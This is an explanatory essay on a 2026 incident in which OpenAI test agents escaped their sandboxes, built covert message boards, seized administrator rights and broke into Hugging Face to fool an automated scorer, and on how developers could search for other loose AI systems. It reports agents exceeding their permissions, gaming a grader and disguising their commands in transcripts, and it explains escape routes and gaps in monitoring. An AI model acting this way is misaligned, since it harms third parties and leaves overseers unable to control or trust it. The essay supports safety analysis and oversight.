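# Whether other uncontrolled AI systems exist after a first escape, and how they would be found

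## What an uncontrolled AI system is, and the incident that raised the question

An uncontrolled AI system is one that runs or acts where its developer or operator has not authorised it and cannot promptly stop it. Whether such systems exist became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published a month later, called this the first known case of a collective of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

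Hugging Face had caught an intruder but for several days could not tell whose model was behind it. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI, which owned the model, did not know for a week that its agents had breached anyone. If a leading developer can miss a breach by its own agents, other systems could have got loose, there or elsewhere, without anyone noticing. "Loose" covers several different situations, and in each a different party can shut the system down. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a developer runs a large model.

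### How a developer runs a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day, is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint, so what people call one model is often several related files. A stored file does nothing until the developer loads it onto inference servers, which are machines with specialised chips that take in text and compute what text should come next.

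An inference server outputs only text. The developer adds a harness to turn that text into action. The harness is an ordinary program that needs no special hardware. It sends the task to the server and reads the reply. If the reply requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command, the harness has the action carried out, adds the result to the record so far, and sends the full record back to the server. A model running in this loop is an agent, and the stored record of its reasoning, actions and results is a transcript. The loop can run for hours or days with no person involved. One set of weights can serve many agents at once, so counting agents gives the number of runs but not the number of copies of the weights.

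The agent acts inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems and usually from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The harness uses a credential (a password, key or access token) to connect to the inference server, and the sandbox uses others to connect to the services the developer allows. Two features of OpenAI's research environment mattered later. Many agents held the same credential for an internal store of software packages, so that they could install the tools they needed, and the store was connected to the internet so that it could fetch those packages.

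When people say that an agent escaped its sandbox, they are describing its actions, which reached systems outside the sandbox. Its weights stayed on the inference servers, and every further step it took still passed through those servers. In the same way, a person can break into a computer in another country without leaving their chair.

### Four things that "loose" can mean

Most people picture an uncontrolled AI system as copied weights running on someone else's machines. Suppose a thief, or an agent with access to the right storage, copies the weights file out of the developer's systems without authorisation, which security staff call exfiltration, and someone starts the model on rented chips abroad. The copy would keep running even if the developer changed every password it owns. To stop it, the developer would have to find the machines, get whoever controls them to shut them down, and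 do the same for every further copy. A US government notice on export rules, quoted in Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, warned that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". The file can be, but running it still takes compute, meaning chips and time on them, which someone has to supply.

A harness can also run outside while the weights stay where they are. A hypothetical agent might open an account with a cloud company, install a copy of its harness on a cheap rented server and give it a stolen key to a commercial model. A customer could also set up an agent with a legitimate key and forget about it. In either case, the model's developer can act alone by revoking the key or closing the account it belongs to, if it can distinguish the agent's traffic from that of ordinary customers. The harness could continue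 if it had a second key or access to another company's model, but it would sit idle without any model to call.

In an unauthorised internal run, the weights and the harness are both still on the developer's own machines. An agent with administrator rights might start extra jobs on the company's cluster, or an approved test might turn into unapproved activity. The developer can end the process and cut its network connection. This is the easiest case to stop, as long as someone notices and the agent has not gained control of the tools needed to do so.

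The last possibility is leftovers, meaning accounts, code, keys or messages that remain after a run ends and that a later run can use. They can exist even when nothing is running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on July 19, 2026, agents using one of OpenAI's internal models found key material left behind by earlier agents in other runs and used it to create a new administrator credential for themselves. Ending every run doesn't remove leftovers. Someone has to find and delete them, replace the exposed keys and often rebuild the machines.

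All of these differ from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, operating lawfully on its owner's hardware without anyone tracking it. Hugging Face ran such a model during the incident. Its staff first tried to analyse the intruder's activity with commercial models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the analysis on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Outsiders know this only because Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions it. The model was untracked, but its operator had authorised it and could switch it off at any moment. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on purpose also controls it, even though it may do a lot of harm and the police may want to find it.

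### The incident, from May to July 2026

The trouble began with tasks that agents could not complete. On May 8 OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet exercise that depended on online documents, in a sandbox with no internet access. The agent tried to get at them through the package store and failed, but its attempt left a file there. On May 12 another agent, which lacked a database file, used the store to leave a note asking anyone who had the file to upload it. By the next day other agents had come across notes of this kind and were writing their own. This was the first message board. Building it required no break-in, since the shared credential already let agents write to the store. (OpenAI later traced the earliest stray file in the store to April 20.)

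On May 26, agents used the store's outside connection to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents obtained administrator rights over the store.

The first security alert came on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged scanning activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into vulnerable software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. They also saw that agents in the test were using the store as an improvised message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

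Heavy agent traffic crashed the store late on July 4, and a second alert followed on July 5, when responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the store at administrator level. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version, which wiped the message board as a side effect. Cybersecurity testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI's technical report says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not realise the board existed or understand what it meant, although an internal team had seen it in May and responders had described it in June. It seems the people who knew about the activity were not the ones deciding whether testing was safe.

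The fix held for about a day. Minutes after midnight (UTC) on July 8, agents regained internet access, and by that afternoon they had built a new message board by a different method. OpenAI attributes the quick return partly to training. The research model behind most of the activity had gone through training while the old board was in use, and that training had rewarded some of its improvised collaboration. Wiping the store deleted the messages but did not remove this tendency from the model's weights.

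Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI reading agent records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the main board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Between July 8 and July 13, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, knew that their data missed a small fraction of the activity, and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the data.

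On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The intrusion itself ran from Saturday, July 11, to July 13. Agents executed commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one place to having high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

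The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The METR and Redwood investigators found that, within hours of the board's creation, the agents on it had worked out how to produce the flag for any task but had no way to make it look honestly earned. Their transcripts show them wrongly assuming that the scorer would check how they had got the flag. The first accounts had made the motive seem more obvious. OpenAI's July 21 announcement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), described models going after the test's solutions.

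Some experts object to calling any of this "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". This is a fair correction to talk of rebellion, but it somewhat overstates how closely the agent followed its instructions. OpenAI had asked for solved exercises, not an attack on another company, and the investigators quote reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. In any case, whether a system is uncontrolled depends on whether anyone authorised the activity and whether they could stop it, not on the system's motive.

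The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. METR could not establish why so many ended at once. Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the intrusion and begun to contain it. On July 16 it publicly reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole campaign, and said it did not know which model the system used. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data.

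By then, OpenAI's agents were also gaining access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package store's credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and tokens, and obtained administrator rights over a research cluster. On July 20, while removing what the agents had left, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in there and that its own investigation had found an OpenAI address. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. It calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a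 page it has kept updating since.

### Which kind of "loose" this was

The incident was mostly an unauthorised run on the developer's own machines, in the sense that OpenAI's staff launched the evaluation runs deliberately but nobody had authorised what the agents did from inside them. In a stricter sense, an unauthorised run is one where a system starts work that no person launched. That fits only the parts of the incident where agents with administrator rights created their own workloads, as they did on July 19.

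"Promptly" in the definition makes more sense if it includes the time it takes to notice a problem, because the ability to stop agents is of little use to people who don't know they need it. OpenAI arguably never lost that ability. It could have ended the runs on any day from May onwards, and on June 27 its staff looked at the matter and let the run go on. But if the definition leaves out the time it takes to notice, the agents count as under control even during the weekend when they were taking over another company's servers.

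The other large part of the incident was the notes, working methods and credentials that remained after the runs that produced them had ended. For example, the second model that picked up old key material on July 19 had not helped create it and needed no contact with the agents that had. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* points out that current and future GPT versions passing through training or evaluation could already access the attack methods saved in the package store.

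To Hugging Face, the intruder looked like a harness running somewhere on the internet and calling an unknown model. Its July 16 post described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes taking instructions through public services, and said the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one. The agents had put programs on outside machines. According to OpenAI, these were simple scripts and relays that fetched commands and sent back results, while the model choosing the commands ran at OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report does not describe any agent moving its own harness outside the company.

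The remaining question is whether any weights were copied out of OpenAI's systems. In an update of July 28, the company wrote that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. According to the technical report, staff had reported by July 23 that all workloads using that family of models were shut down and the weights "locked down". On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. In the post that accompanied the report, OpenAI refers to "quarantining" the weights. It took these steps after it learned of the incident, and it does not state in any of the three documents whether any weights had left its systems before then.

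OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for not mentioning weights. The technical report lists in some detail what the agents took and moved, and the list includes no weights. But OpenAI said in the same documents that the incident had no impact on customer data, so it was willing to rule some things out. There are two further reasons to want an explicit statement about weights. First, OpenAI did not say whether any of the secrets that agents read on July 19 would have given access to the storage where it keeps weights. Second, on July 29, six days after the lock-down, its staff found and shut down another checkpoint of the same family that was still in use, with little traffic, which suggests that the first inventory was incomplete.

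OpenAI reported in a September 25 update, summarised in *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), that agents in its research environment had sent out training and evaluation data while using third-party services. Nobody can run a model from this data, because it does not include the model's weights. But OpenAI reported the transfers two months after its first disclosure, based on a review of past activity that was still going on.

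The METR and Redwood investigation cannot settle the matter either, because its scope ended on July 13 and excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, when agents had their widest access inside the company. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate its key findings, but has not said whether those included the location of the weights.

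## Whether one escape makes others likely

Other systems have probably escaped without developers noticing. The causes of the July attack were also present in a great many other training and test runs, and several known cases were discovered by luck or because a victim noticed.

Each step is plausible and supported by decent evidence, but the conclusion is vague. "Some" could mean a few stray posts on a wiki or a stolen model running in a foreign data centre, and the argument is much stronger for the stray posts than for the stolen model.

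### Whether the causes were peculiar to one test

In its technical report, OpenAI partly attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that pulled them away from their assignments. If an attack needs all of these at once, there should be few others.

Other findings in the same report make the confluence look less rare. When OpenAI's staff reviewed old training runs, they found that agents cheated, and probed systems they weren't supposed to access, more often as training went on. In one exercise that had nothing to do with hacking, an agent had to set the time on a post on a practice social-media site, but the site gave it no way to do so. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take over the machine and changed the time from there.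 The training process rewarded this, which makes a model more likely to do the same kind of thing again.

Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, made the same point in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). He said it is not very surprising for an AI to cheat on a hacking test, since the test consists of break-ins, but that cheating on other tasks as well suggests a deeper cause. He compared it to a pupil who cheats in every class instead of only in computer class.

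Agents had also reached Hugging Face at least once before. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research workload found six Hugging Face user tokens exposed on the internet, used them to create a repository there, and set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service. They got out through a web-access service, not the package store. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack, more than six weeks later. That is reassuring about the investigation's timeline, but agents still reached the same company twice by separate routes.

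One mistake by an outside organisation that tests several companies' models can affect all of those models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave agents internet access on purpose, switched off the developers' cyber safety filters and misconfigured some of the prompts. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the test's scope in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 invented online identities and pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The other five models tested did nothing out of scope, presumably in much the same conditions. So a permissive environment is not enough to produce this behaviour, and the choice of model matters a good deal. OpenAI lists AISI's case among several in which its models reached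 the public internet during outside evaluations, all separate from the Hugging Face incident.

Experts disagree about how much these cases have in common. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected that people were lumping different failures together. OpenAI's agents broke out, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done it deliberately. Martin thought the failure they shared was that nobody was monitoring.

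Both can be right, since Martin describes how the agents got access and Hobbhahn describes what they did with it. But Martin's point is less comforting than it sounds, because if the common factor is a lack of monitoring, the conditions that produced the known cases would also keep others from being noticed.

In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and harness of its commercial products. The argument that shared causes make other escapes likely therefore applies mainly to training and evaluation runs with reduced safeguards. It applies much less to the ordinary chatbot, although customers start so many sessions that even a far lower rate might produce a few cases.

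### How many runs met those causes

Many of the tens of thousands of agents in the July test got tasks that were effectively broken. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often. OpenAI has since reviewed millions of past runs, so even a very rare behaviour would have had many chances to appear.

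Still, only about 1,200 agents joined, which is at most 6% if "tens of thousands" means 20,000 or more. These were not 1,200 separate escapes, because most of the agents found a board that others had already built. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had instead assumed a few agents broke out separately, or that one agent had spawned several helpers.

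A better measure is how often agents came up with the idea on their own. Besides the main board, Cotra counts three others in the same package store and at least two places on the open internet where agents exchanged messages during this one incident. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR's staff that the models involved had tended to create improvised boards since at least May. Even these cases are not fully independent, because training had already rewarded some of this collaboration, but there are too many of them to be explained as a rare accident.

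### How the known cases came to light

The Hugging Face attack was discovered because the victim detected it, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents only after an unrelated alarm. AISI had no monitoring designed for its test either, but general monitoring detected unusual network traffic.

OpenAI's later disclosures offer a rough test of the whole argument. In its July 28 update, the company said that its models had broken into four accounts on four services, and that it had "not identified any other activity" of comparable severity or scale, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. That list was incomplete. On September 9, independent researchers named at least 12 more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had taken unauthorised actions, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more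 websites, researchers say*. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government sites. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described an "extensive and ongoing review", according to *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (Associated Press, 2026).

TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by September 26. A notification does not imply a break-in. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) links the notices to a broad review that the company began after the Hugging Face attack. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*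 (2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the new incidents "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them for months.

In some of these cases, the developer knew what had happened but kept it secret. OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and the company did not disclose this for weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The public would have been wrong to treat that silence as evidence that nothing had happened, but it is not evidence about OpenAI's ability to detect such incidents. The October cases are better evidence about that ability if the delay was in discovering them rather than in disclosing them.

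Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer with a short list of incidents had fewer of them or searched less. US Representative Greg Casar complained in a follow-up letter to OpenAI that the company had not said how many times its models had gained unauthorised internet access from training or evaluation. In a footnote in its earlier reply, OpenAI had acknowledged activity in May and June without describing or counting it. The long list of OpenAI cases does not prove that OpenAI is the worst offender, because developers with shorter lists may have searched less.

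### Why an escape says little about the weights

The argument holds up well so far, but it is only about what agents did. Many people who worry about "loose" AI are worried about copies of the model itself.

The main reason to doubt that a sandbox escape leads to weights outside the developer's control is that the weights sit on separate inference servers. Agents that get onto the internet have left only the sandbox, the least protected part of the developer's setup. To copy the weights, they would have to get into machines that the developer guards more closely, partly because a competitor could use a stolen model. Developers also limit how much data can leave those machines. The agents would then need to move a very large file without anyone noticing and find enough hardware to run the model.

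A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives in its account of the attack was 731 megabytes, so the model would be nearly 1,400 times as large. Agents can split a file into pieces, as they did with a much smaller archive, but all the pieces still have to cross the network.

Some sceptics conclude that an escape tells us nothing at all about the weights. That goes a little too far. Take a model under test. Let E be the event that it escapes its sandbox and W the event that it copies its own weights out of the company. By Bayes' rule,

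P(W given E) = P(W) × P(E given W) / P(E).

An agent generally has to get out of its sandbox before it can reach its weights, so P(E given W) is close to 1, and P(W given E) is roughly P(W) / P(E). If the two events were unrelated, P(E given W) would equal P(E), and news of an escape would not change the estimate of W. Suppose, for illustration, that someone had put W at one in 100,000 and E at one in ten. News of an escape should raise their estimate of W tenfold, to one in 10,000, which is still small. If escapes were so common that E was one in two, the news would only double the estimate.

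On July 19, agents got into OpenAI's internal systems, which should change the estimate more. The secrets they read that day included credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also obtained tokens for the service that manages identities and access in its cloud, and opened public entry points that could have exposed part of the research infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI does not list any inference server or weight store among the systems they reached, but the events of that day make it less safe to assume that those systems are separate and better guarded.

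The claim that such movement leaves traces is partly true. OpenAI's tools raised alarms, although its staff underestimated the early ones. But agents also tampered with the records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had appeared to run one command while running another. These were small, obvious trials, and the investigators saw no agent successfully rewrite its history, but they could not rule out success after July 13. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two were looking at different records. A theft of weights should also show up in storage and network logs, which are better evidence than transcripts if agents could not alter them.

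### What the separate-servers argument leaves open

All of this applies only to copied weights. A harness running outside the developer's systems on borrowed credentials reaches the model through the developer's customer channel, so limits on large transfers do not affect it.

The July agents had several of the things needed to start another AI system. They were running code in a container that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. By July 12 they had taken dozens of third-party keys from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI does not say which services those keys opened, but a working key to any commercial model would have been enough. There is no sign that any agent tried to start another system. They were trying to fool a scorer, and they already had a model to call.

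Unauthorised runs inside a developer fall outside the argument too, since the weights never have to move. METR studied this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI before the attack. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against efforts to find and remove them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The findings should be treated with some care because each company could have withdrawn from the exercise without public notice.

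Investigators keep finding things that agents left behind, so there is no need to argue from probability that such leftovers exist. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by models and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. AISI's agents also left accounts and materials that later agents could have reused.

### The dispute over who has to prove what

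The newsletter post *…but have the weights left the server?* pointed out that OpenAI took days to notice the escape, and called on the company to show that no copy of the model was running on someone else's computer. It argued that developers should have to do this after every sandbox escape. Its author did not think a copy was likely, and admitted to having kept quiet at first for fear of seeming alarmist. But the post argued that other safety-critical industries have to show that their failure rates are extremely low, and that "I'm pretty sure it's OK" would not satisfy their regulators.

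Critics replied that the demand had no basis, because nobody had reported a breach of the weights by a model or anyone else. They also cited the separate servers and said that an intruder moving through OpenAI's own infrastructure would set off many more alarms than one leaving a sandbox. Others noted that people had already asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records, which might settle the matter.

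The reply was that this relies on OpenAI to know about any other escapes and to disclose them. The company had missed the attack, it held all the logs, and it was relying on AI to help read them. One reader of the post wanted legislators to make independent forensic access a condition of operating at this scale. After METR and Redwood published their findings, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has to the wreckage of a plane crash.

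The two sides were mostly answering different questions, one about whether a copy was likely and the other about who should provide the evidence. The critics were right that a copy was improbable, and the later disclosures, which reporters describe as involving websites, accounts and data, have not changed that. But the developer should still provide evidence, because only it can check, checking takes little effort compared with the harm if the reassuring guess is wrong, and OpenAI turned out to be worse at noticing problems than the critics assumed. "Prove" is too strong a word, since no log can rule out every possible theft. The post ends with a more modest request for as much evidence as possible to convince independent experts. A developer could meet that request by stating where it kept the weights, what had access to them during the incident, how much data left those machines, and who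 outside the company had checked.

Neither OpenAI's published documents nor METR's investigation goes that far. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) includes a line that sounds like a denial, "no agents left OpenAI's network", but it is a machine-written summary of press reports in an incident database and does not mention weights.

### Actions, runs and weights

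Other unauthorised actions are known to have occurred, including the May activity at Hugging Face, AISI's 10 runs and the incidents OpenAI disclosed in the autumn. More very likely remain unreported, because OpenAI was still disclosing months-old cases in October.

It is much less clear whether other unauthorised runs persist now. In the Hugging Face case, the activity stopped when the runs ended or responders shut them down, and a harness that relies on stolen keys can run only while those keys work. Past misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that anything is still running. But METR thought small rogue deployments were plausible in the spring, when models were weaker. Cotra wrote in late August that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents would probably be able to keep a covert, persistent rogue deployment going inside an AI company. It is reasonable to suspect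 that a small or short-lived run exists unnoticed today. A run that has survived a determined search is much less likely, though the likelihood is increasing.

There is little reason to think that a frontier model's weights are running elsewhere. Agents would have to reach guarded machines, move an enormous file and find hardware to run it on, and nobody has published evidence that they managed even the first step. The Hugging Face attack makes a loose copy somewhat more probable, mainly because of how far agents got inside OpenAI on July 19, but still not likely. People could also steal a model, but an agent's escape from a sandbox is hardly evidence of that.

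## What evidence would rule out other loose systems

After an escape, a developer that wants to reassure people will usually say that it searched for other loose systems and found nothing. This means little unless the developer also reports which places the search covered and how likely it was to find a loose system if one existed. That probability is the search's sensitivity. A search with a sensitivity of 0.1 misses a loose system nine times out of ten.

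### How vets show that a disease is absent

Animal-health researchers have worked on the same problem for about four decades. A country that wants to sell cattle abroad has to convince buyers that its herds are free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* that it can't do so with certainty, because that would require testing every animal at once with a test that never errs, and neither is possible. For scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, EU law has dropped the word "free". It now offers a status of "negligible risk", according to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, a 2024 assessment of that country's claim.

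Searchers must first decide what counts as a case, which population they are searching, what period their claim covers, and the lowest level of infection they want to be able to rule out, which vets call the design prevalence. An AI developer's report that it found nothing is hard to interpret without the same details. For example, a company that counts only break-ins as cases can honestly report none while its agents are leaving messages on strangers' websites.

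Polio surveillance in Australia shows how much the last of these choices matters. Most polio infections cause no symptoms, so the system relied on doctors to report sudden limp paralysis in children under 15, which occurs in at most about 2% of infections, and to send in stool samples. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, calculated the system's chance of detecting the virus. If one person in 100,000 carried it, or about 199 people nationwide, the chance was 8.2% in any month. At one in a million, or about 20 people, it was 0.9%. The researchers began with even odds that the country was free of polio. Five years without a detected case raised that probability to 96.9% at the higher level of infection but only to 56.5% at the lower one. People who ask about loose AI systems usually want to rule out a handful of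 cases, or even a single one, so their problem is closer to the lower level of infection.

Evidence of this kind also loses value over time. With a 0.9% chance each month, five years of surveillance would catch a lasting infection about 42% of the time, which alone would have raised confidence that the virus was absent from 50% to about 63%. The published figure is lower because Watkins and colleagues allowed for the virus arriving again from abroad. Under the standard formulas collected in Sergeant's *Important formulae for surveillance* (2012), a monthly sensitivity of 8.2% and roughly a 1 in 360 chance of a new arrival each month limit confidence to about 96.9%, however long the surveillance goes on. An AI developer starts new runs every day that earlier searches don't cover, so the limit on its confidence depends on how often those runs go wrong.

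### The formula for an empty search

Let L be the number of other cases someone expects before the search. If the cases arise rarely and independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the chance that there are none is exp(−L). Now suppose the search finds each case with probability s, its sensitivity. The chance that it comes back empty is exp(−Ls). By Bayes' rule, the chance that there are no cases, given an empty search, is the first number divided by the second:

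P(none remains, given an empty search) = exp(−L) / exp(−Ls) = exp(−L(1−s)).

With L = 1, the chance that no other case exists is 37% before any search. A search that finds nothing raises it to 61% if s is 0.5 and to 90% if s is 0.9. The table shows how these probabilities change with L.

| Expected other cases (L) | No search | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
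| 0.1 | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 37% | 61% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% | 95% |

Nobody can measure L in advance, so it has to be a judgement, and reasonable people's estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more. L also depends on what counts as "loose". For forgotten accounts and keys at a large developer, an L of 5 seems modest. For copied weights, 0.01 might be fair, and the answer would then be reassuring even without a search.

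Searching for copied weights can still be worthwhile. Meletis and colleagues describe the expected cost of error, which is the chance of missing a case multiplied by the damage it would do. With L at 0.01, a search that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and finds nothing lowers the chance of a loose copy from about 1% to about 0.1%. If a loose copy could do enormous damage, that reduction may be worth more than finding another stray account.

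The formula treats L as fixed, but an empty search is also evidence about L. Someone who expected five cases and trusted a sensitivity of 0.9 should have given an empty result only about a 1% chance. If the search does come back empty, they should suspect that L was too high or that the search was less sensitive than they thought. The formula also assumes that cases arise separately, which the July agents did not, so it is better to count message boards than agents. A cluster like that is easier to find than a lone case, because finding any one member exposes the whole cluster. Sergeant's formula gives the chance of finding at least one of d cases as 1 − (1 − s)^d. If 30 agents are involved and the search has an independent 10% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one about 96% of the time.

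### Measuring sensitivity with planted cases

A developer can measure s by planting cases and counting how many the search finds. Its staff might slip altered transcripts of past incidents into the archive, start a harmless unapproved job on the cluster, or send a model-sized dummy file out through the network. The people running the search should not know what was planted or where.

Suppose searchers find all 30 planted cases. If their true sensitivity, s, were 0.90, this would happen only about 4% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). So s is at least about 0.90, with 95% confidence. If they missed one of the 30, the lower limit would fall to about 0.85. To show at the same confidence that s is at least 0.99, they would need to plant about 300 cases and find every one.

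The weakest part of this method is its assumption that real cases resemble the planted ones. Staff tend to plant cases they can imagine, which are the same cases they built the search to find. A break-in by an agent that disguises its commands, as some of the July agents tried to do, may be much harder to find than an ordinary one, so planted cases should include disguised ones. Results for one kind of case also do not carry over to another. A test with thirty doctored transcripts measures how well reviewers read transcripts, but not whether anyone would notice a copied weights file.

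Developers have published little evidence of this kind. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has come closest. After learning of four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests, it ran a much wider scan of its records, which found all four again. With only four cases, that result supports a sensitivity of at least about 0.47 with 95% confidence. Even that figure is generous, because three of the four had come to light in an earlier Anthropic scan, so incidents that scans tend to miss had little chance of being included in the test.

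### Places the search did not cover

A search's sensitivity has to account for the places nobody looked. If a search covers 60% of the records and finds 90% of the cases in them, its overall sensitivity is 0.54. A test that planted cases only in the covered 60% would still give 0.9. Under World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) standards, searchers may examine part of a population only if they can justify extending the result to the rest.

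Anthropic's first scan shows how a gap in coverage can hide a case. The scan covered the transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it missed a set in which Claude also had access. Staff came across the missing set in August while gathering records for outside investigators. It contained the fourth incident, which better analysis of the first set would not have found.

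Random sampling takes less work than searching every record. If n randomly chosen records contain no cases, then with 95% confidence the rate of cases is at most about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because at a rate of 3/n, a sample of n records would contain no cases only about 5% of the time. If reviewers recognise only a fraction s of the cases they read, the limit rises to 3/(ns), which follows from Sergeant's formula for the design prevalence.

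The rule works well for common behaviour. If 3% of agents were using a secret message board, 100 random transcripts would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the rule is nearly useless for one-off events such as a single break-in, which a sample will probably miss. If reviewers read 3,000 transcripts from an archive of ten million and find nothing, the rate is at most about one in a thousand, which still allows 10,000 cases. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before the summer the company reviewed some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

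The rule also doesn't apply to anything outside the archive that was sampled. Developers sometimes fail to keep the records that a search would need. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the company's safety filters and the logging of flagged traffic. No escaped agents were involved, but a reviewer who relied on the list of flagged chats would have found it empty because logging was off, whether or not any chats should have been flagged. The raw transcripts still existed, so someone could read them later. If a developer has deleted the transcripts too, or an agent worked where none were kept, there is nothing to sample.

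### Why a second search may add little

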